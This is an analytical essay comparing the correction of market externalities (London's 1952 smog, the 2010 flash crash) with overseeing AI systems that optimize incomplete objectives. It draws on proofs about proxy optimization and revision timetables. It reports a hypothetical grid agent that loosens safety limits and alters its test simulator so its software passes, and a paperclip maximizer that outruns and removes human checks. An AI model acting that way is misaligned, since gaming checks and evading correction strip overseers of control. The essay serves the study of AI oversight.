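# Why the Correction of Market Externalities May Not Carry Over to Advanced AI

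## Market externalities as a precedent for AI with an incomplete objective

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. For example, a dye works and a merchant may agree on a price for cloth that leaves out the harm to people downstream, whose water the dye pollutes. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) proposed what became the textbook remedy, a tax that makes polluters pay for the damage they do. Governments have also used bans, licenses and liability law. They have often acted late, but in many cases these measures worked. Petrol no longer contains lead, and fish have returned to rivers that used to carry raw sewage.

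AI researchers have described a similar problem in machines. If engineers build a system to pursue an objective that leaves out something people value, nothing in the design protects what they left out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats the damage that markets have done as a warning about AI. Others find the comparison reassuring, since societies dealt with smoke and sewage and can presumably deal with the harm that AI causes. Whether they are right depends on what made the earlier repairs possible, and on whether the same conditions would hold for a powerful AI system.

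### The basic terms

Russell gives an everyday example of an incomplete objective on Aventine's podcast *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. A passenger asks a taxi driver to go to the airport, but getting there is only part of what the passenger wants. A driver who treated it as the whole objective would drive at 180 miles an hour and run over pedestrians on the way. Human drivers don't do this because they already know a great deal about what else passengers care about.

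Suppose that a very literal automated driver takes the request instead. The driver is an optimizer, a process that keeps changing the world to raise a score, as a profit-seeking firm also is. Its score, the number of minutes saved, is a proxy objective, the measurable target that an optimizer has in place of everything people care about. The safety of pedestrians is an omitted attribute, something people value that the proxy objective leaves out. Pedestrians' injuries are also an externality, because pedestrians have no part in the deal between the passenger and the taxi company, and the fare stays the same when the car hits one of them. The passenger may be hurt too, if the car ends up in a ditch. This is a limit of the comparison with markets, because an externality harms outsiders, while a bad proxy objective can also harm the person who set it.

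The difference affects who has a reason to fix the problem. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes "direct alignment", where an AI system serves its operator's goals, from "social alignment", where it serves the goals of everyone it affects. In the paper's example, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize the time people spend on a social network, and political polarization rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted this. The system has failed to serve his goals, so he has his own motive to repair it. In the other version, he learns of the polarization and carries on. The system then does what he wants but harms other people, and somebody else has to make him stop. Polluters have mostly been in this second position.

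A correction here means a change in rules, prices or objectives that stops or repairs a harm. The correction delay is the time from the start of the harm until a correction takes effect.

### The fossil fuel industry as a machine

Russell's comparison starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build a machine to optimize a fixed, known objective and then supply the objective. The approach is much older than AI, and Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that other fields share it: control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize losses and economists maximize utility. He also counts corporations and nations among "agents", his term for anything that perceives and acts. This makes it easy to treat a company as an optimizer with a badly chosen objective.

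Russell took that step in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, and he credited the idea to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. On this view, a corporation resembles an algorithm that maximizes something like a discounted stream of quarterly profits, with no term for the stability of the climate. Its employees have their own preferences about the future, but those preferences have little effect on what the company does, and the job tends to change them. John Thornhill quoted a shorter version in a Financial Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted: "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine." In the conversation with Pinker, Russell added that people had warned of the danger a hundred years earlier and that the industry had prevailed anyway.

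Russell doubts that the designers of an AI system could list everything missing from its objective. In the exchange published by the Future of Life Institute, he noted that lists of human values cover what people already argue about, such as schools and hospitals. The color of the sky is not on these lists because nobody can change it, yet many people would be upset if somebody did. A designer who writes down a thousand terms may have missed a million. Russell also claims that an optimizer will typically push whatever the list omits to extreme values, because doing so yields a little more of what the list contains. A theorem on omitted attributes formalizes this claim.

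Pinker raised two objections, and both deserve an answer.

Pinker thought it absurd to suppose that engineers would build a powerful system around one goal. People who design a car do not aim only at speed; they also include brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell replied that the number of goals does not matter, since any set of goals amounts to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking can still be wrong. One item on Pinker's list, the catalytic converter, is itself the correction of an externality. Brakes and steering protect the buyer, and carmakers had commercial reasons to supply them, but the catalytic converter mostly protects people outside the car. American manufacturers fitted it to most new cars from the 1975 model year because federal law, passed decades after cars had become common, set emission limits that they could hardly meet otherwise.

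Pinker offered a simpler explanation for the damage from fossil fuels. People like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the external damage. This is the standard economic account, and it needs no superintelligent entity. It seems sufficient to explain how the damage began, but it is weaker on why the damage continued after the danger was known, which Russell's word "outwitted" partly captures. A government could add the missing price, but a company that would lose by it will spend money and talent to prevent, weaken or avoid it. In the Aventine interview, Russell compared this to tax law, which legislators have been writing for 6,000 years while well-paid lawyers keep finding ways past it. He expects the same contest with any machine whose objective conflicts with the rules placed around it, on worse terms for the people writing the rules.

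The comparison is useful even if both men are right. In a market with missing prices, as in an AI system with missing terms in its objective, a strong process raises a score and uses up whatever the score does not count. We can use this similarity to tell where to expect damage, but not whether anyone will repair it.

### The reassuring argument

The case for expecting repair rests on history. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

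1. Markets left things that people valued, such as clean air, out of prices, and firms and households damaged them.
2. People noticed the damage, and governments corrected it.
3. An AI system with an incomplete objective does damage in the same way, by neglecting what its objective leaves out.
4. Therefore people will notice the damage that AI does, and governments or developers will correct it.

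This is a respectable argument, and the history of technology provides some evidence for it. Russell told Carnegie Council (2020) that the death rates per mile in the early days of motoring were horrifying and that nobody would tolerate them now. Better brakes, driver training, speed limits, turn signals and collision warnings accumulated over decades, and he expected self-driving cars to go through a similar process. AI also provides a small precedent. In an online exchange, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, told Russell that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it across the world. When Russell mentioned click-through, the rate at which users click on what the system shows them, LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years ago because it was the wrong objective. Russell tells the story, in a dialogue published by the Future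 of Life Institute, to show that a capable company did exactly what LeCun had called stupid, but it equally shows that the company noticed and changed the objective. In the same dialogue, Russell said he did not find destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, partly because there would probably be early warnings and people would respond with strong restrictions.

The argument is weakest where it moves from history to prediction. The historical claim is true of many harms but not all; by Russell's account, it is false so far of carbon dioxide. More importantly, the corrections that did happen depended on particular conditions. Smoke cleared because particular people found out about it, had the means to object, and had enough time for their objections to take effect. An AI system could do damage in much the same way as a market but differ from it in all of these respects, in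 which case the resemblance would give no reason to predict repair. Russell told Carnegie Council that under a wrong objective, the smarter the machine, the worse the outcome, which is a reason to expect some difference. Experience with correcting weak optimizers may therefore be a poor guide to correcting strong ones.

It helps to look at one repair closely enough to see what it depended on.

### London, 1952 to 1956

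In the winter of 1952, most London households still heated their rooms with open coal fires. Each fire warmed the family that lit it, while nearly all of its smoke went to the neighbors. The price of coal covered only mining and delivery, so the harm from the smoke was a clear externality. Unusually, almost everyone in the city both caused this harm and suffered from it.

On December 5, a layer of warm air trapped colder air beneath it in the Thames valley. Smoke from household chimneys, factories and power stations collected at street level until the wind changed on December 9. Buses stopped running, and in some districts people could not see their own feet.

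Londoners were used to fog, and few realized at first that this one had killed many people. The victims were mostly old people, infants, and people with heart or lung disease, groups that die in larger numbers every winter. The harm became clear from the death registers, where registrars in Greater London recorded 2,062 deaths in the week ending December 6 and 4,703 the week after.

Finding the cause and the size of the effect took much longer. In 1954 the Ministry of Health attributed about 4,000 deaths to the fog and put down to influenza the later deaths that had kept mortality above normal into the new year. Michelle Bell and Devra Davis re-examined the records in *Reassessment of the Lethal London Fog of 1952* (2001) and estimated about 12,000 excess deaths between December 1952 and February 1953. In a 2004 paper with Tony Fletcher, they argued that influenza could account for only a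 fraction of the later excess. If the higher figure is right, Parliament acted on an estimate of about a third of the true toll. That was enough, because the public and its representatives needed to know only that smoke had killed thousands.

The government was in no hurry. Harold Macmillan, the minister responsible for housing, advised his colleagues in a memorandum that they could not do very much but could seem to be very busy. But Members of Parliament kept asking questions, and the newspapers kept covering the subject. In July 1953 ministers appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir Hugh Beaver, an engineer and industrialist. In its final report, in November 1954, the committee estimated the economic cost of air pollution at roughly £250 million a year and called for a large cut in smoke over ten to fifteen years. Gerald Nabarro, a backbencher of the governing party, then introduced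 his own bill, which he withdrew in 1955 after the government promised to legislate.

The Clean Air Act became law on July 5, 1956, 43 months after the fog came down. It prohibited dark smoke from chimneys, with some exceptions, and allowed local councils to declare smoke control areas where households could burn only smokeless fuel. Public money paid much of the cost of converting fireplaces.

Enforcement was gradual. The ban on dark smoke did not take effect until June 1958, and councils declared their smoke control areas one by one. Another smog killed several hundred Londoners in December 1962. The smoke cleared over the 1960s and 1970s, though not only because of the Act, since gas, electricity and central heating were replacing coal fires anyway. The cleaner air came too late for the people who had already died, whether 4,000 or 12,000.

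The 43 months from the disaster to the statute are an imperfect measure of how long correction took. The ban on dark smoke took effect about 66 months after the fog. Coal smoke had also been shortening lives in London long before 1952. John Evelyn complained of it to Charles II in a pamphlet of 1661, and Victorian parliaments passed laws against factory smoke but left household fires unregulated. Counted from Evelyn's pamphlet, the delay is nearly three centuries. The 43 months cover only the response to a shock, in a city that already suspected the cause and had a rough idea of the remedy.

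### Four conditions for a correction

Four features of this history seem to have made the repair possible:

1. The harm was slow enough to answer. The fog killed thousands of people in a city of about eight million and then lifted. An inquiry that sat for sixteen months, followed by a bill that took longer still, could arrive before the damage had outgrown any remedy.
2. The harm could be undone, at least in large part. Smoke leaves the air within days once the chimneys stop producing it. The deaths were the irreversible part, and they were a small share of what London stood to lose.
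3. People could see the harm. They saw and smelled the smoke itself, and public registers turned scattered deaths into a number that nobody could easily dispute.
4. Institutions had to answer the people who were harmed. Londoners voted, wrote to newspapers and had members of Parliament, and ministers breathed the same air.

The London case illustrates the four conditions, but because it was chosen for its success, it cannot show that the repair would have failed without any one of them. London also had other advantages, such as a solvent government and a smokeless substitute already on sale. And societies can sometimes act before the full harm occurs, as governments did when they signed the ozone treaty in 1987. Still, the conditions are plausible, because people cannot respond to harm they do not know about or restore what is permanently lost. The conditions also tend to fit the harder cases.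 Correction has gone much worse for carbon dioxide than for coal smoke, and carbon dioxide is invisible, stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and will harm many people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

### How corporations differ from superintelligent AI

If corporations are optimizers with bad proxy objectives, then societies have long experience of living with such optimizers. Some people go further and call corporations superintelligences, because a large company can do things no single person could. If that were fully true, the record of governing companies would be direct evidence about governing advanced AI.

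Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, argues that companies are superhuman only at work that many people can share. Boeing designs a better airliner than any one engineer could. On work that does not divide well, a company is about as good as its best employee. If a firm the size of Microsoft had had to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its strongest player and would still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide public that chose its moves together. The page argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

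Much of the pressure that keeps companies in check comes from rival firms, governments, trading partners and the public. The people in these groups think as fast as the company's own staff and are at least as clever. Individuals inside the firm also face pressure. A chief executive may decline to do something profitable because it could lead to prison. Even a tobacco company, in Arbital's example, employs people who would balk at a plan that destroyed them along with everyone else.

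For contrast the page uses the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI system whose only objective is to produce as many paperclips as possible. The main differences are these:

| | A corporation | A superintelligent paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Could think and act faster than people or firms can react |
| Growth | Hires more people, who must explain things to one another in words | Could enlarge a single mind, or run many copies that cooperate perfectly |
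| Self-improvement | Cannot redesign the brains of its employees | Could improve its own algorithms and build on each gain |
| Rivals | Faces firms of equal size, and governments | Could turn a lead of two months into an overwhelming one |
| Strategy | Uses plans that people can think of and understand | Could use tactics that no human has imagined |
| Dependence on others | Needs customers, suppliers and workers | Could gain so strong a position, e.g. through new biotechnology, that it need not bargain |
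| Limits on its aims | Its people have lives, consciences and legal liability | Has no aim besides paperclips, and would remove anyone in the way |

The entries in the right-hand column are possibilities, as the word "could" indicates. They describe a hypothetical, extremely capable system, and several depend on how much capability each round of self-improvement adds, which Arbital leaves open. The list is not evidence that such a system will exist. It shows only that the claim "we manage corporations, so we can manage superintelligence" needs an argument that these differences do not matter. Arbital calls the error of omitting that argument "precedented therefore harmless". It also criticizes people who say that corporations are the real danger and leave AI out of the discussion without first showing that AI is safe or very unlikely to become so powerful.

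Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He grants that companies are agents of a sort and somewhat superintelligent, but sees limits to both the quality of their ideas and their speed. Pooling many people's ideas improves the best one, with diminishing returns, and the people in charge must still recognize a good idea when they see it. To discuss speed, he borrows the distinction in computer networks between throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, and latency, the time a single piece of work takes. A company is like a hard disk sent by post, which delivers a lot of data at once but takes days to arrive. Hiring can raise a company's throughput, but the company can't respond faster than the people each decision has to pass through, and in practice it responds more slowly than they would alone. Miles thinks this slowness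 is a large part of why governments, which are also slow, can sometimes keep up with companies. Software, by contrast, might combine high throughput with low latency.

He also assumes, for simplicity, that the companies in the comparison do not use AI. Real ones do, which complicates the comparison. A company that owns and runs an AI system has an address, a bank account and directors whom a court can summon, so some of the pressures that work on companies would reach the system through its owner. But the company would also be acting partly at the speed of its software, while its regulator might still be working much more slowly.

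## A model of correction: how often an optimizer's objective must be revised

The statute came 43 months after London's fog. That was soon enough for coal smoke, but it could be far too late for a harm that grows faster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a mathematical model for calculating how speed and delay trade off. They prove that an optimizer with a fixed, incomplete objective will, under certain conditions, eventually make things worse. They then ask how often somebody would have to revise the objective to prevent this.

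### Attributes, resources and a partial objective

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Welfare rises whenever any attribute rises while the others stay the same. Resources are finite, so only some combinations are feasible, and beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

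An overseer, who may be a user, a designer or a company, wants welfare to be as high as possible but can act only through an optimizer. The overseer gives the optimizer a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and the rest are called the omitted attributes. The model assumes only that the optimizer changes the state continuously, stays within the feasible states, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible. The overseer does not know what route the optimizer will take.

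Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a system that ranks content on an online platform. Welfare is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the optimizer runs, welfare rises a little, levels off and then falls quickly, while the proxy keeps rising. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also eventually leads to a loss of welfare.

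### When a fixed objective does harm

If the optimizer settles in a final state, then by Theorem 1 every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. This would improve its score, so it would not have settled in that state. The theorem is a precise version of Russell's claim that an optimizer pushes whatever the proxy omits to extreme values.

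Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad, since people might be able to live with the minimum, or gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss. Theorem 2 shows that, for any level of welfare, however low, welfare ends up at or below that level if a condition called compactness holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of every continuous proxy that omits some attribute and rises with the attributes it includes, however the optimizer works.

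Compactness requires that the states that resources allow and that provide at least some chosen level of welfare form a closed and bounded set. If the world keeps moving in any one direction, it eventually requires more resources than are available or falls below the chosen level of welfare. This is usually because of diminishing returns. If each further unit of an attribute adds less welfare for the resources it uses, an optimizer that keeps raising a few attributes at the expense of the others will reach a point where the exchange lowers welfare, and it will continue past that point. Without diminishing returns, leaving attributes out of the objective can be harmless. For example, if a unit of clean water always added twice as much welfare as a unit of anything else and used the same resources, an objective that mentioned only clean water would lead to the best feasible state.

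In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) examines both theorems and asks when maximizing a proxy does harm. He finds compactness both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because harm also requires lower bounds that let the neglected goods fall far enough. In his example, people care about two things, such as happiness and beauty, and welfare is their sum. The optimizer raises only happiness and ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Compactness holds whether the world starts with 3 of each or 2 of each, but welfare falls from 6 to about 4.25 in the first case and rises from 4 to about 4.25 in the second. Welfare rises in the second case because beauty can fall only from 2 to zero, which is less than the gain in happiness.

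The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of welfare that has a worst possible value. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can still do great damage within that limit. The objection therefore weakens the claim that misalignment is "arbitrarily" costly more than it weakens the practical worry. If the best feasible state contains some of every attribute, Theorem 1 alone shows that the optimizer will end in a worse state than the best one, though perhaps not worse than the one it started in.

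Neth also notes that these results are about the long run. Without further assumptions about the optimizer's route, they don't establish how soon the harm arrives. This is a serious gap for the question of repair, because a harm that takes two centuries to develop leaves plenty of time to change the objective.

### Whether a more accurate objective would be enough

A designer might try to avoid the problem by writing a better objective at the start. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how accurate that objective would have to be.

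*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who train a powerful agent and release it only if its values resemble human values closely enough. In one example, the agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which together have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a collision, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. It would pass any test that tolerated disagreement about a quarter of the settings, and with enough power it would choose the collision.

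This can happen in much larger worlds too. If there are finitely many possible states and people regard none of them as perfect, an error about a single state is enough to make the agent rank the worst outcome highest. In a continuous but bounded world, Cross and colleagues prove that if the test tolerates any error at all, some catastrophic set of values will pass it. Their construction adjusts the human values slightly and adds a very narrow spike at the worst state. The test will almost never sample a state under the spike, but a strong enough optimizer will pursue the worst state.

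They also consider agents that care about every attribute people care about but weigh them differently. A restaurant's AI system might count both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients for fewer meals or worse ingredients for more. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, such an agent can settle at any point where no attribute can rise without another falling, even the worst such point for people. Including every attribute in the objective therefore prevents waste, but it does not remove the danger.

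These proofs show that some bad objectives can pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the spiked function as unnatural and expect that the most natural objectives to pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a theory of which objectives training tends to produce, which they do not have.

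In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about, and ask how many bits of information a designer would have to supply to make such an objective safe. To define "safe", they compare acting at random with skillfully pursuing a random goal. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls will probably fall over, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They set a threshold between the expected results of these two cases and call any expected result below it catastrophic.

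They then prove that the number of bits is at least the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among the outcomes that an arbitrary goal would lead to. The second grows as the agent becomes less likely to be able to bring about any particular outcome. The designer needs to specify a list of safe outcomes, because circumstances may rule out any one of them. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

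Marklund and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid this trick once somebody had thought of it, but could not list all the others in advance. They suggest that one fully described outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

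Those figures are guesses about scale, and the proof behind them makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Real preferences have far more structure. If a person dislikes one blackout, we can infer a good deal about how they would value the next. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes that have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits would remain enormous, but this also assumes that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the safe groups were so broad that a capable agent could nearly always reach some member of one, that factor would almost disappear.

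The three papers prove different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every proxy that omits an attribute leads to ruin under certain conditions, which include scarce resources and attributes that can fall far. Cross and colleagues assume neither an omitted attribute nor an unlimited loss, but they show only that at least one of the objectives that pass the test leads to ruin. Marklund and colleagues assume neither attributes nor resource limits. Their result concerns average performance across possible worlds, and it assumes an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best plan for its objective.

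They all find that a weaker optimizer is less dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information in it can improve on the starting level if the designer limits the agent's capabilities by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The theorem guarantees that such an amount exists, under a mild condition, but provides no way to find it. They also stress that their theory covers only objectives fixed in advance, and that designers can usually change an objective that turns out badly. They leave open whether continual updating would prevent catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simpler model provides a partial answer.

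### Revising the objective at intervals

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell does not require revising the objective. If the optimizer could keep every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the proxy would be a gain in welfare. But the optimizer would have to protect many attributes that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the overseer can step in at regular intervals, look at how the state has developed, and then leave the objective alone, replace it or switch the optimizer off. This achieves very little without further restrictions on the optimizer. Within any interval, however short, the optimizer could increase its score by raising a mentioned attribute slightly while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one. An overseer who wants to be safe in the worst case must therefore switch the optimizer off at once and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

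To get a more useful result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it does not destroy resources. An efficient recommendation system may still reduce the diversity of its content, but only to the extent that this helps raise revenue or engagement. They also assume that welfare and costs change smoothly, with no increasing returns.

The overseer now has to decide which attributes to mention, and should choose those with the highest sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the welfare gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up:

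sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is welfare, C is the resource cost and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, with no tie at the cutoff, there is a neighborhood around the current state in which any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves welfare. This is because the optimizer moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more, though the sensitivities change as it does so. The gain grows in proportion to the distance traveled, while the error from using out-of-date sensitivities grows with its square, so the gain is larger over short distances.

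Proposition 4 turns this distance into a timetable. An optimizer cannot travel farther between two revisions than its top speed multiplied by the time between them. If a circle with that radius around the current state fits inside the safe neighborhood, welfare is sure to improve:

maximum speed × time between revisions ≤ radius of the safe neighborhood

An optimizer that is ten times faster therefore needs revisions ten times as often. The overseer can repeat the procedure, choosing new attributes each time, until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive and choosing between them no longer helps. The process may stop there without reaching the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the overseer could reach the best state by combining regular revisions with an optimizer that leaves omitted attributes untouched, but this result requires both sets of assumptions.

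### A worked example

The following example does not come from the paper. A town cares about two things, the output of its factories (s₁) and the cleanliness of its river (s₂). Welfare is s₁ + s₂. Resources limit the town to states where s₁² + s₂² is at most 100, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The town starts at (6, 8), where welfare is 14, and gives an optimizer the objective of raising output.

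The starting point already uses all the town's resources, so the optimizer can raise output only by moving along the curved boundary, which makes the river dirtier. This improves welfare at first because output is the scarcer of the two attributes, with a sensitivity of 1/12 against 1/16 for the river. Welfare peaks at 14.14 after 1.42 units of movement, where the two attributes are equal. It falls back to its starting level of 14 at 2.84 units and reaches its lowest level, 10, at 9.27 units, where output is 10 and the river is at 0.

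Suppose that the overseer needs 43 months to respond, as Parliament did after the London fog. The results for three optimizers that differ only in speed are:

| Speed (units a month) | Welfare peaks after | Net loss begins after | Lowest point after | Welfare at 43 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 months | 28 months | 93 months | 13.56 |
| 1 | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | 9.3 months | 10 |
| 10 | 4 days | under 9 days | 28 days | 10 |

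The 43-month delay is late for all three optimizers, but the town's net loss is only 0.44 with the slow one, against 4 with the other two. To avoid any net loss with this delay, the optimizer would have to move at less than about 0.066 units a month. Each further unit of movement also reduces welfare by more as the delay goes on, from about 0.2 when welfare is back at 14 to almost 1 near the end.

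Output and welfare rise together for the first 1.42 units, so a trial that ended there would succeed on every measure and mislead anyone who judged the objective by it. The objective becomes wrong later because the town changes, even though nobody made a mistake at the start.

Now suppose that the overseer reviews the objective every 20 months and always tells the optimizer to raise whichever attribute is scarcer. The slow optimizer moves 2 units between reviews, going back and forth around the best point, and welfare never falls below its starting level of 14. An optimizer that moves 1 unit a month reaches the end of the curve, where the river is filthy, and stays there until the review. With its new objective, it passes through the best point after about eight months and continues to the other end, where the river is spotless and the factories produce nothing. Welfare is 10 at every review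 because the overseer, despite choosing the right objective each time, leaves it in place for too long.

Including both attributes in the objective would not have been enough either, because their weights could still be wrong. If the objective counted output three times as heavily as the river, the optimizer would stop at about (9.5, 3.2), where welfare is 12.65. Cross and colleagues describe this problem. The town could tolerate a smaller error, because the final state is at least as good as the start as long as neither attribute's weight exceeds the other's by more than a third.

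The example shows only that speed and delay have to be judged together, because a delay that is tolerable at one speed can be too long at another. Its numbers don't describe real AI systems, since nobody has measured an AI system's speed in these units or knows the size of the safe neighborhood for a whole society.

### What the guarantee depends on

Proposition 4 requires a limit on the optimizer's speed, and the overseer must know that limit when setting the timetable. If the optimizer becomes faster between reviews, a previously safe timetable becomes unsafe. Hiring more reviewers will not help unless they shorten the time between reviews. The safe distance depends on people's values and the available resources, so the overseer cannot enlarge it by trying harder.

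The overseer must also see the state, including the attributes that the objective leaves out. In the town, an overseer who watches only factory output sees no sign of harm until the river is dead. Designers often omit an attribute because it's hard to measure, which makes this requirement difficult to meet. To choose the right proxy, the content platform's overseer must know how much another unit of community well-being is worth, but the designers could hardly measure community well-being at all. The model also doesn't account for an optimizer that interferes with the overseer's information, as the grid agent did when it modified the simulator.

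The overseer must also be able to correct the optimizer. In the model, the optimizer accepts a new objective immediately and stops when the overseer switches it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that their solution works only if the optimizer does not hinder such changes. Companies often hinder them, which lengthens the correction delay.

The model has only one overseer, whose welfare is at stake and whose values are known and stable. Unlike most polluters, that overseer always wants to repair the damage. When a harm falls on many people, they may disagree about what to restore first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited human rationality and the combination of many people's preferences to future work. Each would probably lengthen the delay or make a revision less accurate. The assumption that the optimizer is efficient also makes correction easier, since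 a wasteful one could do harm within any interval.

Three of the conditions from the London case therefore have counterparts in the guarantee: slow harm, visible harm, and institutions that can be made to act. Reversibility does not, because there is nothing to undo unless a revision comes late. In the town, an overseer who finds the river at 0 can tell the optimizer to clean it. Welfare then returns to 14 after 6.4 months at 1 unit a month, or after about 20 days at 10 units a month. A faster optimizer therefore repairs reversible harm faster, though the town still loses welfare in the meantime. If the river could not recover, the instruction would achieve nothing and welfare would stay at 10.

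## Speed: when harm grows faster than institutions respond

The optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single speed, and if an overseer knows that speed, they can work out how often to revise the objective. In debates about real AI systems, "speed" refers to at least three different rates, and people often treat evidence about one as settling a question about another.

| | What it measures | Harm for which it matters most | Effect on correction |
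|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | How much a running system does in an hour | A single episode, such as a market crash or a computer break-in | The episode may end before anyone understands it |
| Growth of capability | How soon new systems can do what older ones could not | Harm that existing rules and safeguards did not anticipate | Safeguards go out of date between reviews |
| Spread of use | How soon people and firms take a system up | Harm that grows with the number of users, such as job losses | Complaints may come only when the system is hard to give up |

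London's smoke came from the number of coal fires, and the harm from leaded petrol likewise grew with its use. The familiar cases of successful correction therefore mostly concern harms that grew over decades as a product spread, and they offer little experience with harms that grow at the other two speeds.

Financial markets provide some, because software took over much of their trading before AI systems could do much else.

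### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Bad news about European debt had already unsettled investors, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was down about 2.5 percent. Orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since the early morning.

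At 2:32 on May 6, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The volume target was a proxy objective, and price was an omitted attribute. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using human traders and software that took price and time into account.

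High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trades increased the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3 percent from the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly 2,000 a second, but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

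At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4 percent in the 23 minutes after it. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

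Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of these systems paused at once. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real or a data error, and some firms withdrew from the market. With hardly any genuine offers left, orders met placeholder quotes, and shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges canceled all of these trades after the market closed. The main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

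Nobody had time to diagnose the problem between 2:41 and 2:45. The pause worked anyway because the exchange had chosen the trigger and the response beforehand, so nobody needed to know who was selling or why. A single case can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing suggests that it helped. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it, and they recommend short preset pauses.

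### Automatic halts after the crash

Regulators then extended the same idea. On June 10, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules under which exchanges would pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes. The rules at first covered S&P 500 companies, and in September the SEC extended them to about a thousand large companies and some investment funds. In April 2011, according to the Federal Register's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the exchanges filed a replacement called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a price band but lets trading continue inside it, which prevents sales at a penny.

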